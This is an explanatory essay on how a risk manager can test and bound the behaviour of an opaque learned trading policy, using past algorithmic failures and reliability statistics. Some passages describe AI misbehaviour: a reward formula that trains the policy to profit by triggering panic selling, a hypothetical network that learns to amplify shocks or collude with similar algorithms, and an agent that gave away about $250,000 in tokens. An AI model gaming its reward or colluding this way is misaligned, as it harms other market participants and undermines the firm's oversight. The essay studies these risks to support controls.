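# How a risk manager can gain confidence in an opaque trading algorithm before markets turn unusual

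## Learned trading algorithms and the risk manager's decision

A trading algorithm is a computer program that sends buy and sell orders without a person approving each one. Some algorithms carry out a decision that a person has already made. If a pension fund wants to sell two million shares, for example, the program splits the sale into small pieces over the day to avoid pushing the price down. Others choose the trades themselves. A market-making algorithm offers all day to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference when other traders accept both offers. Trading algorithms have run on exchanges for decades, mostly using rules that programmers wrote. A growing number now contain parts that learned their behaviour from data, and someone at the firm must decide whether to let such a program trade even though nobody can list in advance what those parts would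 do in every market they might meet.

### The market and an example

An exchange keeps an order book, which lists all standing offers to buy and sell, sorted by price, with the quantity at each price. For a share-index future, a contract whose value moves with the index, the best offer to buy might be 5,999.75 for 80 contracts and the best offer to sell 6,000.00 for 60. Someone who must buy 200 contracts at once takes those 60, pays 6,000.25 for the next lot, and so on up the book. Liquidity is how easily someone can trade without moving the price in this way. It can vanish quickly because the people and programs that placed the offers can cancel them in milliseconds.

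Suppose a firm has a *learned trading policy* for this future, which is a rule, learned from data, that maps what an algorithm observes about the market and its own position to orders. This example policy is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. It is a market maker in one equity index future, and each contract is worth $300,000 (an index of 6,000 points at $50 a point). The firm lets it hold at most 500 contracts, bought or sold, which is $150 million of exposure, and it must stop for the day once it has lost $3 million. Its developers have ten years of data, or 2,520 trading days. Once a second, through a daily session of six and a half hours, the policy reads 24 numbers: the price and quantity at the five best levels on each side of the book, its own position, the last minute's price change, the last hour's volatility and the time of day. It then outputs four numbers,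 a price and a quantity for each of its two orders, one to buy and one to sell.

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, a measure of how widely the price swings. If the index has a volatility of 1% a day, one standard deviation on a full position of 500 contracts is $1.5 million, and a 2% move against the position loses $3 million, the daily limit. Leverage means holding an exposure larger than the money put up for it. If the clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, requires a deposit of $20,000 a contract, then $10 million supports the full $150 million position, and the $3 million loss from a 2% move is 30% of the deposit.

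Value at risk is the loss that a position should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. With daily volatility of 1% and returns that follow a bell curve, the full position has a 99% value at risk of 2.33 × $1.5 million, or about $3.5 million, so the firm should expect a worse loss on one day in a hundred. Value at risk does not measure how much worse that loss could be. Drawdown is the fall in cumulative profit from its highest point so far to a later low. A policy that has made $12 million and then slips back to $7 million has had a drawdown of $5 million. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. It is usually stated per year, so an average annual return 10 percentage points above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 5%, gives a ratio of 2. The Sharpe ratio in a trading desk's proposal for a new algorithm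 usually comes from a backtest, a simulation of how the strategy would have performed on past market data.

### Rules that people write and rules that training produces

A market-making program written by a person for the same future could follow three rules. It quotes a quarter-point either side of the middle price. It moves both quotes down a quarter-point for every 100 contracts it buys, and up a quarter-point for every 100 it sells. If volatility over the last hour passes three times its usual level, it cancels all its quotes. Anyone who has read these rules can work out by hand what the program would do on a day when the index falls 15%, though that might be the wrong thing to do.

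The example policy is a neural network, a long chain of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and has no such instructions. Its developers chose only its general shape: 24 inputs, two layers of 256 units each, and four outputs. Training then sets the network's roughly 73,000 adjustable numbers, called parameters.

Training comes in two main forms. In supervised learning, the developers give the network examples with the right answers, such as the order book at millions of past moments and the price ten seconds after each. An automatic procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's forecasts are close to those prices. The network only predicts, so separate code has to turn its predictions into orders. In reinforcement learning, the network produces the orders directly. Instead of right answers, the developers supply a reward, which is a score for what happens after each action.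 The program trades in a simulated market, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make actions that raised the total score more likely.

For a market maker the reward in second *t* might be

reward(*t*) = profit(*t*) − λ × position(*t*)²

where λ (lambda) sets how much the developers dislike large positions. With λ at $0.0001, holding 100 contracts costs the policy a notional $1 a second and holding 500 costs $25. The squared term says everything the developers have said about caution. They have not told the policy when to stop quoting or what to do in a crash, and whatever it does then will be a by-product of the parameters that scored well on the markets in training. A network of this kind also has an output for any input. Give it an order book unlike any in its data and it will still return two prices and two quantities, with nothing in the numbers to mark them as guesswork.

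The example policy is *opaque* in the sense that nobody can predict its behaviour in untested situations by reading its parameters or code. An engineer can inspect all 73,000 parameters, but has to run the policy on a given state to find out what it does there.

The contrast between learned and hand-written trading systems can be overstated. A hand-written system may have many thousands of lines of code, written by people who have since left, and such systems have also behaved in unexpected and harmful ways. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that writes standards for wholesale markets, cites past flash crashes as evidence that existing trading technology already carries risks for the whole market, with or without AI. Still, an engineer can trace the conditions under which a line of ordinary code runs, while a single parameter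 in a neural network has no such meaning on its own.

Language-model agents are trading systems in which a large language model chooses or places the trades. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop. The system takes in prices, news and sometimes charts, stores past experience in memory, has the model reason in words about what to do, turns the answer into orders, and feeds the outcome back in. The model's behaviour comes largely from text unrelated to the firm's trading, and it has vastly more parameters than the example policy. It does write out reasons, but a tester has to establish whether the orders follow from them.

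### Where firms use AI in trading

The example policy gives AI a more direct role in trading than most systems that firms admit to running. According to FMSB's review, which is based on discussions with its members and includes no counts, AI is most commonly used in trading as a small module of a larger system. For example, a learned model forecasts prices and volumes, and a conventional program uses the forecasts to decide how to split up a large order. Learned estimates affect trading somewhat more directly in order routers, which use them to choose which exchange should receive an order. Limits on price, order size and position are separate from the AI and apply to all its output. The review reports no fully autonomous market-facing AI, and it treats generative AI, which includes language models, as not yet used directly for trading. Its example of reinforcement-learning market makers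 quoting corporate bonds is an illustrative scenario. It is hard to know how many firms run something similar, since a firm with a profitable system has little reason to disclose it.

The best recent source for percentages is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, and published on 26 October 2026. It covers financial firms in general, not only trading desks. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and that 105 completed the full survey, which had the detailed questions about AI agents. Of those 105 firms, 80% used agents to support human decisions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the figures for agents with more freedom: 46% of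 respondents had agents that act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions, and 2%, or about two of the 105 firms, had agents with broad autonomy. These categories overlap.

DIGIT reports that no more than 9% of respondents expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments, even counting plans for the coming year. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on a Financial Times report, says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. Human traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents would help keep them in work for a while.

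These numbers need care because the firms reported on themselves and "autonomy" can mean different things. CIO Dive cites a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those had given them autonomy. That is 58% of all firms, against the Bank's 2%. Most likely, the two surveys defined autonomy differently, and only one counted an agent acting within fixed rules as autonomous. The Bank also asked about "AI agents", which firms will probably take to mean language models with tools, so they might leave out a small network that has been quoting futures for years. The 2% is therefore weak evidence of how common learned trading policies are.

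Research on language-model agents is well ahead of their use. Xia and colleagues collected 185 studies up to September 2026. In 80 of them, the system produced trading actions that the researchers evaluated in a backtest, a simulation, a benchmark or live trading.

### The risk manager's position

The example policy must be decided on by a risk manager, who works for the same firm as the trading desk but does not answer to it. Supervisors' rules on model risk also encourage this independence. The roles are separate because the desk's pay rises with its profits, while the worst losses fall on the firm and sometimes on its clients and lenders. The desk also built the policy, chose the backtest and knows far more about both than the risk manager does.

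The risk manager can approve the policy, limit it or refuse it. Limiting it is often attractive. With a cap of 50 contracts instead of 500, a 2% move against a full position costs $300,000, so the firm can misjudge quite a lot about the policy without losing too much. But a small cap also gives up most of the earnings, and the desk will eventually ask to trade the full 500. Refusing the policy gives up its profit and still leaves the firm with risk, because the human or older program that quotes instead can also fail.

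The decision is hard because the risk manager can't go through the policy's behaviour case by case and strike out the bad cases. Sometimes contracts prevent this. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms in the Bank's survey rated as highly material. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood such third-party systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. Even with full access to the network, the risk manager would have too many cases to check.

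Even if each of the example policy's 24 inputs is rounded crudely to one of ten levels, there are 10²⁴ possible market states. A computer checking a billion states per second would need about 32 million years to check them all. The historical record covers too few states to substitute for that check. Its 2,520 days of 23,400 seconds each contain about 59 million observed states, fewer than one in ten million billion of the total.

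The figure of 10²⁴ states is arguably inflated, because many of the combinations can't occur (the best offer to sell is never below the best offer to buy), the inputs tend to move together, and a network will often give nearly the same answer in neighbouring states. Even if only a hundred situations differed in ways that matter, the risk manager could inspect them all in a morning and still not see how losses build up. Each situation shows only a pair of quotes, while losses build up over a run of decisions, as the policy buys, the price falls, and it buys again. One minute of trading contains sixty decisions, and with a hundred situations possible at each there are 100⁶⁰, or 10¹²⁰, sequences to check. The policy also influences which sequences occur. If it sells 500 contracts into a thin order book, it partly causes the fall in price that appears in its inputs a second later.

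## What counts as bad behaviour by a trading algorithm

A trading algorithm behaves badly when it goes outside what the firm, the exchange and the law allow, whether or not it makes a profit. When the firm set the example policy's daily loss limit at $3 million, it accepted that the policy would lose smaller sums fairly often, because a market maker that buys from every seller will sometimes be holding contracts when the price drops. If the policy holds 400 contracts when bad economic news takes 1% off the index, it loses $1.2 million, which is acceptable. If it has built up 900 contracts and the index rises 1%, it makes $2.7 million, but the risk manager should switch it off, because a 1% fall would have lost the same amount and the firm never agreed to take that risk.

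The most obvious way for a trading algorithm to behave badly is to lose more than the agreed limit. It can also send runaway orders, which nobody wanted and which keep coming until someone stops them. It can sell so fast into a falling market that its own orders deepen the fall, which hurts people who have no dealings with the firm. It can break market rules, for example by spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead others about supply and demand and cancelling them before anyone can trade with them.

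A market maker can also behave badly by breaking a promise to keep quoting. Some exchanges charge market makers lower fees if they quote for, say, 80% of the session, which would let the example policy stop quoting for 78 minutes a day. Without such an agreement, stopping breaks no promise. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues note in *The Flash Crash* that market makers had no obligations in the E-mini, the S&P 500 future that the example policy's contract resembles. A program that cancelled all its quotes there during a crash was unhelpful, but this was permitted.

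### Hall's two causes of failure

These categories of misbehaviour describe what an observer would see. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, instead sorts neural network failures by cause. Model failure occurs when the model does not do what people asked, and misspecification occurs when it does what they asked but the request turns out to have been a mistake.

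Hall illustrates model failure with an image classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a panda. Researchers then change the pixels by amounts too small to see, and the classifier labels the picture a gibbon with very high confidence. A trading network might flip from "buy" to "strong sell" after an equally tiny change in prices, and people would struggle to tell whether the flip was an error or a response to real information. In the example policy, a sell order could jump from 10 contracts to 400 because the best offer shows 61 contracts instead of 60.

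Hall illustrates misspecification with the old story of a machine that is told to make paperclips and uses up the universe to make them. The example policy's reward is misspecified in a more modest way, because its only deduction from profit is a penalty for large positions. Suppose that in training the policy quickly sells 300 contracts at an average of 5,999, other traders panic and sell too, and a minute later the policy buys the contracts back at 5,995. It has made 4 points × $50 × 300, or $60,000. The penalty for holding 300 contracts is $9 a second, or $540 for the minute. The policy therefore receives a reward of $59,460 for causing a panic, and training will make it more likely to do so again.

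Hall imagines two future traders, both neural networks. "Val" estimates what assets are worth, buys the cheap ones and sells the expensive ones. In calm years Val outperforms people, so investors move money to it and to similar models, which then need more leverage to keep up their returns. Val can fail because flawed training has made it erratic, or because the market changes in a way it can't adjust to. "Flo" predicts what other traders are about to buy or sell. It might learn that unstable markets offer the best profits, and so learn to make shocks worse, or to collude with similar algorithms. Its trading might give no sign of this on an ordinary day. Both traders are hypothetical, and Hall said he saw neither in the market at the time. The example policy is closer to Flo than to Val, because 20 of its 24 inputs describe other traders' orders.

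The distinction between model failure and misspecification is not sharp, because it depends on what counts as the request. The policy that frightens the market did what the reward formula specified, but not what the developers meant by it. The distinction still matters for testing, because a test that scores the policy by its own reward can expose model failure but will give a misspecified policy a high score. Hall does not let the firm use either as an excuse. In his view, a manager who picks a complex model over a simpler one is responsible for any harm that comes from the difference between them.

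### Runaway orders at Knight and Citi

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, took on positions in 45 minutes that cost it more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the cause was code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones, and the old code counted the shares traded so that it would stop once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the old code's switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, where the switch still turned on the old code.

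When the market opened, 212 small customer orders reached that server and set off the old code, which never stopped because it had no working count. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. Staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven good servers, but this spread the fault to them.

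These were runaway orders. Although no learned model was involved, the cause is closest to Hall's model failure because the router did not do what Knight wanted. Comparing the shares leaving the router with the shares customers had ordered would have caught the problem within seconds. The SEC found that Knight had no such check. The account where the unwanted positions piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order.

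According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the Citi case of 2 May 2022 began when a London trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed the figure into the box for the number of units, creating an order for $444 billion across 349 stocks. The system showed 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 lines visible, and the trader clicked past the ones that could be overridden. Blocks that the trader could not override stopped $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that splits orders over the day in line with trading volume.

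Between 08:56 and 09:10, further controls suspended many of the orders, but the algorithm still sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes, in what became known as the Nordic flash crash. Citi lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the PRA, the Bank of England's arm for supervising banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

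Here too the firm sent orders that nobody wanted, but the algorithm worked correctly, gradually carrying out an absurd request. In Hall's terms, the fault was in what someone had asked for, though the cause was a typing error rather than a badly chosen goal. The desk had no limit that traders couldn't override on the total value of a basket of shares. Citi's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013.

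### Firms that got what they asked for

The next three cases involved no typing errors or accidentally reactivated old code. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders. Its managers used statistical models to decide how much risk to take, and bet mainly that the extra return investors demand for holding risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), an official US inquiry, gives the figures for what followed. On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some debts, and those extra returns rose around the world at the same time. LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month, leaving it with $2.3 billion of capital and more than $125 billion of assets, a ratio of about 54 to 1. On 23 September, fourteen firms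 agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that the fund lost more than 90% of its capital over the year.

Misspecification caused this loss, which was far larger than anything the fund had planned for. Hall points out that LTCM's value-at-risk calculations left out older, more volatile periods such as 1987. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that LTCM's models also understated how much its own positions affected markets. A stress test in which all its bets went wrong together, with no buyers for its assets, would have shown the danger, though the partners might not have accepted a smaller fund as a result.

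Quantitative funds had a similar problem in August 2007, but it was harder to see from inside any one fund. These funds used computer models to buy some shares and sell others, so that their gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would roughly cancel out. From 6 to 9 August, several of the most successful had record losses. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) cites press reports that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week and that a Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August.

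Their explanation is that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash for losses elsewhere. The selling moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further. From 8 August, firms that had been making markets also seem to have pulled back. The strategies rebounded sharply on Friday 10 August, so a fund that had obeyed its loss limit on Thursday missed the recovery.

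Khandani and Lo call their account speculative because the funds' trades are secret and they had to infer it from simulated portfolios and public transaction data. If they are right, each fund's selling was sensible for that fund but deepened the fall for all of them. The misspecification was the assumption that other traders would carry on as usual. A fund could have estimated what it would lose if someone liquidated a similar portfolio. But it would have had to guess how many such portfolios existed, so this is the one case where it's hard to name a check that would clearly have worked.

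The third case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. According to the official report, quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts at 2:32 in the afternoon, when traders were already nervous. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to hedge shares it owned. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. If 20,000 contracts had traded in that minute, it would sell 1,800. If traders then panicked and volume rose to 60,000, it would sell 5,400, even if much of that volume came from traders passing the same contracts to one another.

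The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45 the offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number that morning. The exchange paused trading for five seconds, the price steadied, and by 3:08 the future had nearly returned to its starting price. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors' orders, so much of the harm fell on people other than the seller. A minimum price, or a cap on sales tied to the number of contracts others were offering to buy, would have slowed the selling.

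### How few cases involve machine learning

Knight, Citi and the seller of 2010 ran rules that people had written, and LTCM's managers made its decisions themselves. Some of the funds of 2007 may have used learned models, but Khandani and Lo reproduced the pattern of losses with simple trading rules. So the best-documented failures provide little direct evidence about learned trading policies. They show how damage spreads once an algorithm sends the wrong orders, and exchanges process those orders the same way whether they come from a neural network or old code.

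One reason for the shortage is that until recently little could go wrong. Hall cites a Dutch regulator's survey of trading firms that found machine learning was widespread but mostly consisted of linear and logistic regression, simple methods that combine inputs in a weighted sum.

The clearest recent case is a small one involving a language-model agent called Lobstar Wilde. In February 2026, ForkLog reports, a developer gave the agent a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000 and told it to turn that into $1 million. Strangers created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. Another user then asked it for 4 SOL, about $300 in a widely used cryptocurrency, supposedly for a medical bill. According to DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*, the agent instead sent its entire holding of the new token, worth about $250,000 on paper. The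 developer blamed a session reset that had wiped the agent's record of what it held.

That was model failure, and a per-transfer limit enforced outside the model would have stopped it. The agent had also failed before it got the amount wrong, since giving a stranger $300 does not help turn $50,000 into $1 million. The case is weak evidence about professional trading, because the transfer was a gift rather than a trade and the agent had none of the controls a regulated firm would have.

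Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) describes the indictment of Wu, an employee of Two Sigma, a large quantitative fund. Prosecutors accuse him of changing the parameters of trading models without permission, then changing more of them to hide what he had done. Hall's two causes don't cover such tampering, because the model that is trading is no longer the one the firm approved. An automatic comparison of the running parameters with the approved ones would reveal any change. The risk manager needs that comparison for the example policy too, since nobody would notice by eye that a few of its 73,000 parameters were different.

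### Three statements that a test can contradict

"Do not behave badly" is useless as an instruction to a tester, because no result could show that the policy had broken it. European supervisors make a related demand. Linklaters' *MiFID II*, a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Securities and Markets Authority issued in February 2026, explains that each trading strategy must result in observable behaviour that firms can test. For the example policy, the risk manager might write:

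1. A hard limit: the policy sends no order that could take its position past 500 contracts, bought or sold, if other traders filled that order and all its open ones on the same side. Once it has lost $3 million in a day, it sends no order that would enlarge its position.
2. A statistical claim: the policy loses more than $1 million on no more than 1% of trading days.
3. A rule of conduct: within any ten seconds, the policy sells to existing buyers no more than 10% of the contracts they were bidding for at the five best prices when the ten seconds began. The same rule applies to its purchases from existing sellers.

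A single order can break the hard limit, so code can check each order against it. The check has to count open orders. If the policy holds 480 contracts and sends an order to buy 50 more, it is still under the limit of 500 when the order leaves, but could hold 530 a moment later. Knight's position limits made the mistake of ignoring open orders. The limit applies to the policy's orders rather than its losses, because the firm does not control the price. If the index drops 5% in one jump while the policy holds 500 contracts, it loses $7.5 million before any program can react. The firm can promise to stop adding to the position after a loss of $3 million, but the loss may still grow.

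No single day can contradict the statistical claim. Over a year of 250 trading days, a policy that just meets it should average 2.5 days with a loss above $1 million. Three or four such days would not be a reason to reject the claim. If bad days are independent, the chance of seven or more is about 1.4%, so seven would be good reason to reject it. But bad days tend to cluster, so seven would be less surprising and weaker evidence against the claim. Like value at risk, the claim does not limit how large the losses are on bad days, and it applies only to the kinds of days on which it has been tested.

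Conduct is the hardest of the three to turn into a test, because many market rules depend on intention. Spoofing is an offence because the trader intends to cancel the order, and nobody can find that intention in a network's parameters. The risk manager therefore has to choose something observable that stands in for the harm, which here is a disorderly market. As the FCA sets it out, the rule that Citi broke requires systems that do not send erroneous orders or otherwise contribute to a disorderly market. The 10% in the example is arbitrary, and a real firm would choose the number from data on how quickly new orders refill the book.

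### Selling into a falling market as instructed

The seller of May 2010 is an awkward case for any such definition, because its algorithm followed its instructions and broke no limit set for it. The exchange, CME, defended the orders as legitimate hedging in line with market practice, in a reply quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), a finance blog. They made up 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the algorithm was selling. CME's defence is reasonable, because everyone who sells in a falling market pushes the price down a little, and a market where people can sell only when prices are rising isn't much use to someone who needs to reduce a risk.

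But volume does not show how many people are willing to hold what the algorithm sells, so share of volume is the wrong measure, just as it was a bad instruction. Over the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, the traders who normally stand between buyers and sellers never held a combined net position of more than about 6,000 contracts. The program had more than twelve times that to sell.

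The rule of conduct leads to a different conclusion from CME's. Selling 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes is an average of about 450 every ten seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues cite other researchers who found that only about half the orders sold straight to existing buyers, which leaves roughly 225 contracts every ten seconds. The whole book held fewer than 1,050 contracts on the buying side, so the rule would have allowed at most 105. The selling therefore counts as bad behaviour by this definition. The cause was misspecification, because the instruction ignored price, and the people who gave it are responsible.

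The example policy can hold only 500 contracts, so its selling alone could hardly cause a crash. But 150 firms with policies like it could sell 75,000, and August 2007 showed that similar models may all sell in the same week. Applying the rule to the policy has a cost. Suppose the policy holds 500 contracts in a falling market, and the five best prices show bids for 200 contracts, which other traders replace every ten seconds. The rule lets the policy sell 20 at a time, so it needs just over four minutes to sell them all. If the index falls steadily by another 1% in that time, the delay costs about $750,000, possibly on a day when the policy has already reached its loss limit.

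The desk will want an exception for such days, and the risk manager should decide on it before trading starts. An exception would turn the rule off in the markets it was written for. A firm under UK rules also has limited room to grant one, because the duty not to contribute to a disorderly market, as the FCA states it, still applies when the firm is losing money.

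## Unusual markets and what a clean record proves about them

A market can be unusual for a trading algorithm because a rare but always possible event has occurred, because the market's statistical patterns have changed, or because traders' responses to one another have altered it. Suppose the example policy had no serious failures in its ten years of data. How much that should reassure the risk manager depends on which kind of unusual market comes next.

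### Rare, changed and reactive markets

Daily returns can be pictured as draws from an urn full of paper slips. Most slips show moves of less than 1%, and a few show falls of 7%. If the slips never change, a 7% fall is just a rare draw, and anyone with a long enough record can estimate how often to expect one. *Value-At-Risk and Extreme Returns* (Danielsson and de Vries, 1997) lists the worst days for the S&P 500 between 1987 and 1996. The third and fourth worst, falls of about 7% and 6%, would be rare draws of this kind.

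Data from before a market changes is a poor guide to how it behaves afterwards. In *Time-Varying Tails*, Li and Peng (2026) tested a 99% value at risk for the S&P 500 that was never updated. Losses should exceed this threshold on 1% of days, but in the crisis of 2008 and 2009 they exceeded it on 10.7%, which is about 27 days in a 250-day year instead of two or three. Updating the estimate over time lowered the figure to 4.8%, still nearly five times the intended rate. Noticing the change during live trading is a separate, hard problem.

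In a reactive market, the conditions a trader faces depend on who is trading. This was true for the quantitative funds that sold against one another in August 2007. Price data from earlier years gave little warning, because the danger came from how many funds held the same shares. Other traders could also react to the example policy. If a rival notices that the policy sells heavily whenever there are few bids, the rival can cancel its own bids, wait for the policy to sell, and buy at a low price. A weakness that would have appeared by chance once in 50 years might then appear every afternoon.

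A real event can fit more than one description. The S&P 500's 20.5% fall on 19 October 1987 could have been an extremely rare draw or a sign that the market had changed. The market was also at least partly reactive, because many institutions were running programs that automatically sold index futures as prices fell. We can't tell from one day's data how much each of these contributed.

A market can also be new to the policy even when every number in it is ordinary. Suppose the policy holds 400 contracts, as it does most weeks. Volatility is twice its average, as it is after most economic announcements, and bids are thin, as they are most lunchtimes. But announcements have always come in the morning, when bids were plentiful, so the policy has never traded under all three conditions at once.

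Such gaps are common. If ten of the policy's 24 inputs moved independently, and each reached a certain level in one second out of ten, all ten would be at those levels together only once in 10 billion seconds. The ten years of data contain only 59 million seconds. The combination would still pass a check that compares each input with its own historical range.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, regard this as typical of software. They write that failures come from "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. A network that behaves well when the index falls 10% might therefore still fail when it falls 3%, unlike a bridge, which can carry 30 tonnes if it can carry 40.

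### The rule of three

The easiest case for the risk manager is a market whose patterns never change and whose days are independent of one another. Say the policy fails if it loses more than $5 million in a day, and let *p* be the chance of this on any given day. The chance of *n* days without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

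(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might put its risk at zero. They credited the rule to Hanley and restricted it to *n* above 30.

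With 2,520 clean days, the upper bound on the policy's daily failure rate is 3/2,520, or about 0.12%, which is one failure every 840 trading days, or 3.3 years. The policy may fail less often than that, but if the true rate were any higher, it would have had less than a 5% chance of going ten years without a failure.

The firm would presumably want a better bound than one failure every 3.3 years. To support a claim of less than one failure in 20 years, it needs about 3 × 20 = 60 clean years, and the E-mini has only existed since 1997. If the policy fails once, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. Ten years of data then support a bound of only one failure every 2.1 years, and the 20-year claim would need 95 years of data. These bounds assume that the developers did not choose the policy because it did well on those same days, which would inflate its backtest.

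Modest claims need much less data. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean trials as 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*), where *c* is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 10% after 29 clean trials, below 1% after 299, and below 0.1% after 2,995. So 299 trading days without a loss above $1 million, a little over a year, would support the risk manager's statistical claim that such losses occur on no more than 1% of days.

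*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests in which people try to get harmful output from language models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the odds that its harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of almost 14, but the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur checked eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

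For the example policy, the same calculation might compare a failure every 10 years with one every 20. The chance of a clean decade is 37% at the higher failure rate and 61% at the lower one. If a risk manager began by thinking the two rates equally likely, ten clean years would raise their confidence in the lower one only from 50% to 62%.

### Why ten years may count as four trials

Trading days are not independent, and the days that matter most are probably the least independent. Crash days come in bunches, as Li and Peng point out, so a given number of them carries less information than the same number of independent crashes would. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the data do. It depends on what someone wants to estimate.

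Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a simple model of this in which one failure makes another more likely on the next trial. Suppose that once the example policy has failed, it has a 90% chance of failing again the next day, so that bad spells last ten days on average. The clean record still shows that such spells begin no more than about once in 3.3 years. But because of their length, the policy could be failing on 1.2% of all days instead of 0.12%. For estimating the share of bad days, the 2,520 days provide only about as much information as 252 independent ones.

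By contrast, Danielsson and de Vries argued in 1997 that the most extreme days in the S&P 500 hardly cluster, noting that no two of the sixteen worst days from 1990 to 1996 were adjacent. But six of those sixteen fell within about nine weeks, between 7 August and 10 October 1990. A trading policy that couldn't cope with the market in those weeks would have had several chances to fail, so its results on the six days are better treated as evidence about one episode than about six separate ones.

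In the example policy's data, the calm days may have no bearing on the question at all. A policy could quote sensibly on 2,400 quiet days because they are quiet, and still fail in a crisis. Suppose the ten years contain only four separate stress episodes and the policy survived all of them. If *p* is now the chance of failing in one episode, the bound comes from

(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05

which gives *p* = 53%. (The rule of three would give 75%, because it is a poor approximation for so few trials.) After ten years without a failure, the risk manager cannot rule out that the policy is more likely than not to fail in the next crisis.

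Lowering that bound to 10% would take 29 clean episodes, or more than 70 years at four per decade. The current bound is consistent with the daily bound of 0.12% because crises are rare. A policy can go years without failing and still have about an even chance of failing when a crisis arrives.

Counting episodes also involves judgement. If the trading desk counts one long crisis as three, it has six episodes instead of four, and the bound drops to 39% without any new evidence. Testing the policy on 50 futures markets gives 126,000 days of data but might barely increase the number of separate episodes, because a crisis usually hits many markets at once.

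Developers of large AI models also have difficulty deciding what counts as a trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results that several of them published. OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of a single task, and Anthropic's came from tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. Neither the number of runs nor the number of tasks can simply be used as *n* in a formula that requires independent trials. A reported rate of 0% with no number of trials is worse, because it may have been rounded down to zero.

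### Estimating losses larger than any in the data

Besides how often the policy might fail, the risk manager needs to know how far the market could move in a day. Historical simulation, a common method, treats past returns as the only possible future ones, so it can't produce a loss worse than the worst day on record. In the 1987–1996 data that Danielsson and de Vries used, the market fell 20.5% on the worst day and about 8% on the next worst. Without that worst day in the data, the method would have put the worst case at about 8%.

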